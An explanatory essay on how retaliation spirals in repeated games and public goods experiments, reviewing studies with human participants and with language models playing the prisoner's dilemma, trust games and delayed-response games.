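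*Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023), a review of such experiments, describes two alternatives. Researchers can ask people to choose a strategy in advance and let a computer play it for them. This makes the strategy visible, but real players seldom stick to one rule, and the options may leave out a popular strategy. Researchers can also estimate how often a player cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. This works only if the player has experienced every outcome, and it assumes that nobody remembers more than one round, which is itself in doubt.

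Across the studies Rossetti and Hilbe review, the most common strategies in games without a known end are tit for tat and its variants, always defecting, and grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift is nearly absent, although computer simulations of evolution often favour it. Fudenberg and colleagues chose a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium, but estimated that nobody used it. It would have earned 25.4 points, less than any cooperative strategy in the table apart from grim trigger. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people find it hard to make sense of a rule that returns to cooperation only after both sides have defected. An earlier experiment, by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski in 1996, seemed to show people using the strategy, because players rarely cooperated after defecting against a partner who had cooperated. Fudenberg and colleagues point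 out that those players also rarely cooperated after mutual defection, which fits grim trigger better.

### Partners who give a little more than they get

Researchers can test how a rule affects the other player by programming one of the players to follow it. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002), participants exchanged coins with a program that they had been told was another person. Both players started every round with ten coins and decided how many to give away. A coin was worth half a guilder to its holder and a whole guilder to the other player. The program gave six coins in the first round. After that, one version gave as many coins as it had received in the previous round, and the other gave one more.

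The game lasted 53 rounds. For most participants, the computer removed two coins from a gift in eight of those rounds without telling the recipient. Depending on the group, it reduced the participant's gifts, the partner's, or both in turn, and everyone in these groups knew that this might happen. The table shows the average number of coins that participants meant to give, based on the 184 whose data the researchers used.

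| Partner | No errors | Errors in both players' gifts | Errors in the participant's gifts | Errors in the partner's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the same | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Returns one more | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

Errors reduced giving by about a third when the partner matched exactly, but had no significant effect when the partner added a coin. It made little difference whose gifts the computer had reduced. The gap appeared after only two errors. Participants also rated the matching partner as less kind and more selfish when there were errors, although it followed the same rule with or without them.

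In the straight-line rule for graded cooperation, the generous partner has a response strength of 1 and an unprovoked contribution of one coin, so it gives one coin more than it last received. If the participant copies exactly, contributions rise by one coin every two rounds, and a loss of two coins disappears within four rounds. If both players match exactly, the loss never disappears. If they had started at six coins each and the computer had reduced their contributions in turn, eight losses would have left them giving nothing. The participants still gave 5.2 coins on average, so they must have been adding some generosity of their own.

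The generous partner earned about as much as the matching one, 7.97 guilders a round against 7.86, because participants repaid its extra coin by giving it more. Without errors, the matching partner received slightly more coins than the generous one, but the difference was not significant. An earlier study by the same researchers mixed errors that added coins with errors that removed them. The generous partner did not attract more cooperation than the matching one in that study, so the benefit of generosity may depend on errors that mostly remove coins.

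In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* (2009), Klapwijk and Van Lange had participants and a programmed partner take turns delivering each other's parcels across a city map. The driver earned 60 cents for every second on the road, while the parcel's owner lost €1.40, so a driver who delivered quickly gave up money to save the owner a larger amount. Roadblocks sometimes delayed the partner by seven seconds, but the participant saw only that the parcel was late.

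In the first study, 204 people played eight rounds with a partner that matched the participant's last delivery time, was always quick, or was always slow. With the matching partner, participants finished with 13.6 seconds to spare when there were no roadblocks, 11.7 when roadblocks hit a quarter of the rounds and 9.4 when they hit half. Their trust in the partner fell from 4.0 to 2.6 on a seven-point scale. With the partner that was always quick, they had 12.8, 13.8 and 10.3 seconds to spare at the same three roadblock rates. Participants did not take advantage of this partner, though eight rounds gave them little time to learn that they could.

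The second study, with 122 participants and nine rounds, compared a matching partner with a generous one that delivered four seconds faster than the participant had and a third that delivered four seconds slower. Its evidence for generosity is weaker than the paper's subtitle, *The Power of Generosity*, suggests. Roadblocks cut cooperation by 2.0 seconds with the generous partner and 1.6 with the matching one, so generosity did not protect cooperation on average. Still, when there were roadblocks, people became quicker over the nine rounds with the generous partner but not with the others. The trust results supported generosity more clearly. Trust fell from 4.2 to 3.2 with the matching partner but stayed near 4.3 with the generous one.

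The two teams paid participants a flat fee and entered them in a raffle for gift certificates, so participants gained very little by exploiting a generous program. The programs also never changed their strategies. These experiments show that a slightly generous partner keeps a reciprocating person cooperating through a run of accidents, but not that two people would both choose to be that generous. Van Lange and colleagues add that generosity is a poor choice among competitive people, and that stinginess does better in simulations once errors affect half of all moves.

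### Saying that it was an accident

Ruth would normally tell Omar about the flat tyre. Antonio Arechar, Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand tested the effect of such messages in 2017. In a repeated game with errors, players could tell each other which move they had intended, and they were free to lie. Most messages were honest, although most people lied at least occasionally. Messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high and reduced it when the returns were low.

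The earlier argument about offers to start again also applies to excuses. An excuse is worth believing only if the person giving it has more to gain from continued cooperation than from a successful lie. When the gain from cooperating is small, a false excuse is an easy way to defect twice, so honest players have reason to discount every excuse.

### Language models and a single defection

Researchers have since run the same games on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text they receive. The prompt describes the game and the moves so far, and the model replies with its next move. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had several models play ten-round games. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cooperated with a cooperative partner. But after a partner defected once,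 GPT-4 defected in every remaining round, like a grim-trigger player, even though the partner had gone back to cooperating. It was more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

Later models often cooperate more readily, but how they respond can depend heavily on how much of the game's history they are shown. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models in games of up to 500 rounds. Each model played against copies of itself and was told there was a 99% chance of another round. The number of earlier rounds listed in the prompt varied from none to 80. Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

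The prisoner's dilemma results are much less dramatic than that total suggests.

| Earlier rounds shown | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 94% | 85% |
| The other five models | 3% to 54% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only two of the seven models cooperated less with a longer history. The other five cooperated throughout and never faced a defection, so their results show almost nothing about how they would respond to one. The same is true of people who cooperate throughout a game without errors. The researchers did not reverse any moves, so the first defection in a game came from the models' own randomness. These figures therefore combine how often a model defects first with how it responds to a defection.

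Cooperation declined more clearly in a trust game, where a player has to rely on the other to return a favour. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when shown two earlier rounds and 10% of the time when shown 80. Liu and colleagues also paired two copies of the same model, one shown two rounds and the other 80. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the copy shown 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner, so the drop came from the copy with the longer history.

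They then tested whether the length of the history or its content was responsible. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in most of the models they tested, so the length of the prompt alone was evidently not the problem.

This looks like grudge-holding, but imitation would explain it equally well. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its prompt, so a history full of defections makes another defection more likely whoever began it, and a history full of cooperation favours cooperation. Liu and colleagues suggest that records of defection take up much of the prompt and become a fixed pattern. One way to separate retaliation from imitation would be to keep the number of defections in the history constant and vary which player made them, since a tit-for-tat player reacts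 only to the other player's moves. The invented rounds can't distinguish the two explanations because both players cooperated in them.

In the Harvard experiment, players who looked back further did so to check whether a defection was out of character, and they were more lenient as a result. For the models whose cooperation declined, a longer record mostly meant more defections to react to. Long memory can also reduce cooperation among people, as it did in a 2021 experiment by Shuangmei Ma and others that Liu and colleagues cite.

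### What the written reasoning adds

Liu and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before each move and counted words in these traces. As the history grew, words of suspicion such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common as before, while words about trust and shared benefit became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. In settings where cooperation survived, the traces kept a larger share of language about the long term. Several of the stronger models mentioned past defections in up to about 90% of their traces and still cooperated.

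Word counts cannot show that the reasoning produced the moves. To test this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning traces from a group game, choosing traces that dwelt on the long term. With 80 rounds of history, this training raised the model's cooperation rate from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They ignored the moves when choosing traces, but 98% of the chosen traces ended in cooperation, so the model may have just learned to cooperate. The gains in games it had not trained on make it less likely that it had memorised particular answers, but a general habit of cooperating would also carry over to those games.

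Removing the written reasoning often helped too. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. That is the largest gap any model showed in the game that tested it hardest, so it is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues observe that the written reasoning tends to list past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify. By contrast, people in Chicago escalated less when encouraged to think first, though they were taking money from one another and had no long record to go through.

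### Replies that arrive late

Delay matters because it separates a defection from its punishment. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two copies of GPT-5-mini, or two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, play a 60-second continuous prisoner's dilemma. Each model could change its move every second, but the change took effect and became visible to the other player only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The prompt described the delay and told the model to maximise its own reward. They ran ten games at each delay and measured the last 20 seconds of each game.

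Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Rounds in which one player exploited the other followed the reverse pattern, and mutual defection changed little. In one game with a 5-second delay, a model defected and had not yet seen a response. It attributed this in its written output to the partner's patience and defected again.

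The recovery at long delays is surprising because a player who knew when the game would end should exploit most at a 20-second delay, yet the models exploited less there than at 5 seconds. Suppose both players are cooperating and one switches to defection for good, while the other plays tit for tat. The switch takes effect after the delay, and the reply after a second delay of the same length. In between, the defector earns 5 points a second instead of 3, and afterwards 1 instead of 3. With a 5-second delay, defecting gains 10 points and then loses 2 a second, so it raises the defector's total only in the last 15 seconds. With a 20-second delay, it gains up to 40 points, and the punishment before the game ends can never take away more than that.

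Nishimoto and colleagues attribute this to chains of retaliation. The models mostly played something close to tit for tat and soon returned to cooperation after defecting, so most exploitation came from retaliation and counter-retaliation. Longer delays made these chains rarer. They reproduced both patterns with a simple program that plays tit for tat 80% or 90% of the time and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay.

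The length of the game probably contributes as well. A 60-second game has time for about a dozen replies with a 5-second delay but only three with a 20-second delay. If an echo has barely begun when the game stops, the play looks cooperative. In a game of several minutes, echoes would have time to develop, and the recovery might disappear. Earlier work with people, by Daniel Friedman and others, found that cooperation rose as players could react faster, which agrees with the models' results for delays from 0 to 10 seconds.

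### How much depends on the prompt

Nishimoto and colleagues gave every model the same personality description, with high agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. They attribute the models' quick return to cooperation partly to the high agreeableness. A different description could change how long a quarrel lasts, but they report the effect of delay only for this one. Liu and colleagues instructed their models to aim for long-term rewards, which favours cooperation from the start. Both sets of results therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

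It is risky to treat a model's response strength as a fixed trait, because small changes to the prompt can have large effects. One sentence about mistakes made GPT-4 more forgiving, and asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason before answering cut its cooperation from 100% to 7% in one game. People also behave differently in games with and without announced errors. But the Harvard players knew the error rate and had good reason to adjust when it changed, whereas asking a model to write down its reasoning does not change the payoffs.

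Ten games between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 are more like ten games one person plays against himself than games among twenty strangers. They can show how stable the model's behaviour is under one prompt, but not the variety that Fudenberg and colleagues found, where lenient players, grim players and constant defectors played one another. Copies also share the same habits, whereas the Harvard players had to find out what kind of partner they had. Two copies therefore recover easily from a defection if the model is forgiving, and never recover if it is unforgiving.

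These studies are therefore weak evidence about people. A model may play tit for tat because the human writing it was trained on includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. When a model behaves as people do, it is unclear whether the cause is the same, and when it behaves differently, as with long histories, the reason may be how it processes text. The studies are better evidence about what sets off a spiral between two players that follow a given rule. They show that a record of old defections can prolong retaliation after the players could have stopped, and that a player can mistake a late reply for no reply. Omar can make the same mistake if he skips his turn and Ruth says nothing for a week.

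## Retaliation that spreads through groups

If Omar stays at home because Ruth did, he harms nobody outside their two families. In a larger group, he can't target his retaliation so precisely. Suppose four families pay into a fund for a school minibus. Each has 20 tokens a month, and every token in the fund gives each family 0.4 tokens' worth of benefit. A family gets back only 0.4 for each token it pays in, so it does best by paying nothing. Yet each family would end up with 32 if everyone paid in full, and with 20 if nobody did. This is a public goods game, and many experiments use these numbers.

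Suppose each family has been paying 10 tokens and Ruth stops. If Omar retaliates by keeping his own 10, Ruth and the two families that did nothing wrong each lose 4 tokens of benefit, while Omar has a net gain of 6 tokens. To the other two families, his retaliation looks just like Ruth's free riding (benefiting from the fund without paying), and they now have two defections to respond to.

### Conditional cooperators

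A conditional cooperator contributes more when the others contribute more. To find out how common such people are, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student chose a contribution and also filled in a table saying what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die then picked one member of each group whose table would count, so careless answers could cost money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

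Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen entered zero whatever the others gave, and six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less. Only four matched the others exactly. Among the conditional cooperators, 11.9% of entries were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore expected contributions to "spiral downwards" if such people played repeatedly.

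Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this with 140 students, who filled in the table and also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. Before seeing each round's results, they said how much they expected the others to give. Contributions started at about 8 tokens on average, fell in all six sessions, and were almost always below what people expected of the others. Players adjusted their expectations gradually, putting a weight of about 0.4 on what the others had just given and 0.6 on their own previous expectation.

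The table shows how much this matters. In the first row, all four members give 80% of the last round's average. In the second, they give 80% of what they expect, and their expectations adjust at the gradual rate just described. In the third, three members exactly match the other members' average contribution, and the fourth never gives anything. The figures are tokens per contributing member.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
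|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 80% of the last average | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| All give 80% of what they expect | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Three match exactly, one gives nothing | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the first row, nobody defects outright, but each member's earnings still fall from 26 tokens to 20.8. Two players drift to zero in the same way when each gives slightly less than the other. If members are slow to change their expectations, the decline takes longer but still happens. One free rider among exact matchers does more damage than four people who each hold back a fifth.

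Fischbacher and Gächter ran similar calculations with their students' own tables. When every simulated player matched expectations exactly, contributions stayed level, so the decline did not come simply from people growing more pessimistic. With the real tables, contributions fell about as fast as in the experiment. Giving everyone the same average table changed little until the last rounds, so the decline did not depend on having free riders in the group. That average table was 0.96 + 0.425 × the others' contribution. By the straight-line rule, a group following it would settle at 0.96/(1 − 0.425), or about 1.7 tokens.

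### Learning that giving does not pay

The rival explanation is that players learn that contributing loses them money. To predict how fast they learn it, Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measured how much influence a player has over her own earnings. With N members and a return of m per token, influence is

(1 − m)/((1 − m) + m(N − 1)).

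The numerator is what she can lose by contributing one token, and the denominator, m(N − 1), is what she can gain if each of the others contributes one. For the four families, influence is 0.6/1.8, or one third.

In the black-box experiment described earlier, contributions fell from 46% of the tokens to 15% over 16 rounds when influence was 43%. When it was 11% or 12%, they ended at just over 50%. In the researchers' comparison of 237 published games with 17,940 players, contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points a round, and fell faster where influence was greater. Players also lose less by contributing when the return per token is high, so cooperative people might keep contributing for longer in those games too. But the same learning account fits games in which contributing everything earns each player the most. Players in those games started at only 66% and moved towards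 full contribution faster when they had more influence.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) ran a more direct test in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. They put 616 students into fixed groups of four for nine rounds and varied what players could see.

| What players saw after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round (percentage points) |
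|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 |
| The others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Their own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 |

Showing players their own earnings as well as the others' contributions nearly doubled the rate of decline, even though they could have worked out their earnings from the contributions. The paper concludes that seeing the others' contributions had a negligible effect, but that is too strong. Compared with players who saw nothing, the decline could have been anywhere from 2.2 points a round faster to 0.5 points slower. The experiment had too few groups without feedback to rule out that responses to others doubled the decline.

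Before the main game, the same students played one round with computers that chose at random, so generosity could help nobody, but 82% still contributed something. Only 25% later answered correctly that a player's most profitable contribution doesn't depend on what the others give. This weakens the evidence from the Zurich tables, since someone who thinks matching the others earns more money would fill in the same table as someone who thinks matching is fair.

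Researchers still dispute how many players are confused. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to pass a quiz before playing, classified only 2.5% to 4% as misunderstanding the game, and attributed contributions to social preferences. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of participants in the study's second experiment still got the question about depending on others wrong. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that the study had no comparison group with ordinary instructions and that its participants gave substantial amounts to computers. But Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in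 public goods games*, told some players which strategies earned the most for themselves and for the group, and found no significant change in contributions.

Players who copy the others pass on a fall in contributions whether they are confused or fair-minded, so their motive matters less to a spiral than their response. But the learning experiments show that much of the decline would happen without copying, so a falling average in a group is poor evidence of retaliation.

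### Punishing one person at a time

Group members who can punish a free rider individually don't have to retaliate by cutting their own contributions. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), players saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce a chosen member's earnings. They punished free riders heavily, although they gained nothing materially by doing so. When players were regrouped every round, contributions averaged 3.7 out of 20 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it.

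The free riders in that experiment could not retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a stage that allowed retaliation. Students in groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in either order. A player could buy points against another member, and each point removed 10% of that member's earnings from the round. Anyone who received points then learned who had sent them and could buy points in return.

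Among the 36 students who were regrouped every round, 25% of the 136 punishments led the punished student to punish back. Just over half of these replies were equal to the original punishment, and 13% were harsher. In the last round, contributions averaged 3.1 tokens, compared with 9.3 in a session where punished students could not reply and 1.8 when the same 36 students played without punishment. The size of the gap between 3.1 and 9.3 is uncertain because the session without replies had only 12 students, who also contributed more than the others when there was no punishment. Over all ten rounds, the paper reports average contributions of 3.77 with punishment and replies and 3.59 without either. But the three session averages it gives for punishment with replies (6.80, 2.47 and 5.83) average 5.0, so punishment probably had a larger effect than the reported averages suggest.

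Retaliation against one in four punishments adds a good deal to the cost of punishing. Suppose three families give 10 tokens each and Ruth gives none, which leaves them with 22 each and her with 32. Omar, one of the three who gave, pays 4 tokens for three punishment points, which take 9.6 tokens from Ruth. If she retaliates with three points, he loses another 6.6. A one-in-four chance of this raises his expected cost from 4 tokens to 5.65. If Ruth goes back to giving 10, Omar gains 4 tokens a round, and so do the two families that didn't punish her. If the groups change every round, he probably won't be in her group by then and so will miss this gain.

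*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), the published version, reports the same mechanism. The prospect of retaliation alone made cooperators less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

### Feuds

Nikiforakis's design allowed one reply before the round ended. If each reply had the same one-in-four chance of drawing another, each punishment would lead to an average of r/(1 − r) = 1/3 further punishments, where r is the probability of a reply. But this average reveals little about disputes in which both sides feel wronged, and people may behave differently when they know that a quarrel has no fixed end.

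In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let the players' actions determine the number of punishment stages and set few limits on who could punish whom and when, so nobody could wait for a last stage to punish without risking retaliation. Participants recognised the danger of feuds and chose strategies that prevented them. The rarity of feuds does not show that retaliation is harmless, because people may have avoided feuds by leaving free riders unpunished.

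Some feuds start because both sides think they are enforcing a rule. *Normative conflict and feuds* (Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, 2012) defines a feud as a sequence of mutual retaliatory sanctions, and points out that enforcing one rule can start a feud when another rule is also plausible. Suppose a family with one child pays 5 tokens into the minibus fund while families with three pay 15, and its members think this is their fair share. A neighbour who believes in equal payments punishes them as free riders, and they see the punishment as an unprovoked attack. The result is much like a misreading between two players, except that everyone has seen the contributions correctly.

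### One defection among strangers

People who meet a new partner every time can't retaliate against the person who defected on them, but they could refuse to cooperate with whoever comes next. Suppose 100 people pair off at random each round to play the prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who defects or meets a defector defects from then on. The table gives the approximate average number of defectors in each round after one person first defects.

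| Rounds after the first defection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors out of 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 28 | 49 | 74 | 93 | 100 |

The number of defectors doubles at first, because each defector usually meets a cooperator, who then defects too. Growth slows only when defectors start to meet one another. Most of the people who suffer had nothing to do with the original defection.

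The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that the threat of defection spreading through a group can keep strangers cooperating. Players don't need to recognize each other, because a defector can expect the defection she starts to spread back to her. Until then, she can keep exploiting people who haven't yet met a defection. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probability of another round must be at least 0.5 to deter her in a group of two, about 0.79 in a group of ten, 0.89 in a group of 100 and 0.93 in a group of 1,000. This minimum rises slowly because defection takes only about three more rounds to spread through a population ten times as large.

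The threat can also fail when players are very patient. A player who has just been cheated might keep cooperating to slow a collapse that will eventually reach her as well. Kandori had to assume that cooperating with defectors lowered a player's payoff enough to prevent this. In 1994 Glenn Ellison softened the punishment with a random signal that everyone can see, such as the roll of a public die. On certain results, everyone forgets the past and cooperates again. In the population of 100 with δ = 0.99, the signal could end the punishment with a probability of 9% each round and still deter a first defection, because 0.99 × 0.91 is just above the required 0.89. A collapse would then last about 11 rounds on average instead of forever.

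Both schemes assume that everyone follows the rule. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, show that the schemes fail if even a small fraction of the population behaves in a fixed way regardless of payoffs. A single player who always defects would keep setting off the collapse. Heller and Mohlin add that people in experiments do not behave as contagious punishment predicts.

In one model, players see a small sample of their partner's past moves. Cooperation can last if players cooperate when the sample shows no defections, defect some of the time when it shows one, and always defect when it shows two or more. This works if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Players then gain most by exploiting partners with clean records,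 and mutual cooperation does not survive.

Heller and Mohlin also consider onlookers who can see that a meeting ended badly but not whose fault it was. Each defection then marks both the defector and the victim. To deter a gain of 2 points with a later loss of 3, future partners must defect against a marked player with a total probability of at least 2/3. Each defection therefore causes 2 × 2/3, or 4/3, new defections on average, and the number grows until nearly everyone defects. If T were 4, a probability of 1/3 would be enough, and each defection would cause only 2/3 of a new one. The best information for observers covers only how a player treated people who cooperated. A player can then defect against a defector without harming her own record, and cooperation is possible in any prisoner's dilemma.

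### Disagreements about who deserves help

Indirect reciprocity means judging strangers by how they treated others. In the version most likely to multiply quarrels, people also consider whom the strangers treated that way. Suppose people approve of anyone who helps a good person or refuses to help a bad one, and disapprove of anyone who does the opposite. This works well if everyone shares the same opinion of everyone else. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues examined eight rules of this general type, known as the leading eight, when each person forms private opinions from observations that are sometimes wrong. Most of the rules were no longer stable, and cooperation could drop considerably even under those that were.

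One mistake shows why. Nadia and Leon are two more neighbours, and Nadia wrongly thinks that Ruth has refused to help Omar.

| What happens | Nadia's opinion | Everyone else's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth helps Omar, but Nadia sees a refusal | Ruth is bad | Ruth is good |
| Leon helps Ruth | Leon is bad, for helping a bad person | Leon is good |
| Nadia refuses to help Ruth | Nadia was right to refuse | Nadia is bad |

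After three events, the neighbours disagree about three people. The others will see the next person who refuses to help Nadia as fair, but she will see that person as unfair. Unlike a misreading between two players, the error also changes how people judge anyone who deals with Ruth.

Later work offers several ways to contain this. Laura Schmid and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people keep a graded score for each neighbour, so that one misreading lowers the score without turning a good person into a bad one. Another way is to judge the act alone and ignore whom it was done to. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, study rules of this simpler kind, in which people may also forgive some defections. They compare judging by hearsay or observation with judging only by one's own dealings. Cooperating costs c and gives the other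 player b, n people interact in random pairs, and an onlooker misreads an act with probability ε. Direct experience can support full cooperation if the chance that a pair meets again exceeds c/b. For reputation, that chance must exceed

c/(b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

In a group of 50 people where cooperating has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.5, direct reciprocity needs a two-thirds chance of meeting again to sustain cooperation. Reputation needs only a 4% chance when onlookers misread one act in a hundred. When they misread 30% of acts, reputation fails however likely people are to meet again. In a large population with the same cost and benefit, reputation stops working at an error rate of about one in six.

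Pal and colleagues also examine people who treat the next person they meet as the last one treated them, which lets defection spread through a group. When the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost and the chance of meeting again is 0.99, people who respond only to those who wronged them (direct reciprocity) can forgive up to 80% of defections without inviting more. People who pass their treatment on to others can forgive only about 7%. In simulations where players copied successful neighbours, passing it on led mostly to defection. When pairs had a 50% chance of meeting again, only reputation produced cooperation. At 99%, direct reciprocity did better, so people who will deal with each other often are better off trusting their own experience of a person than someone else's account.
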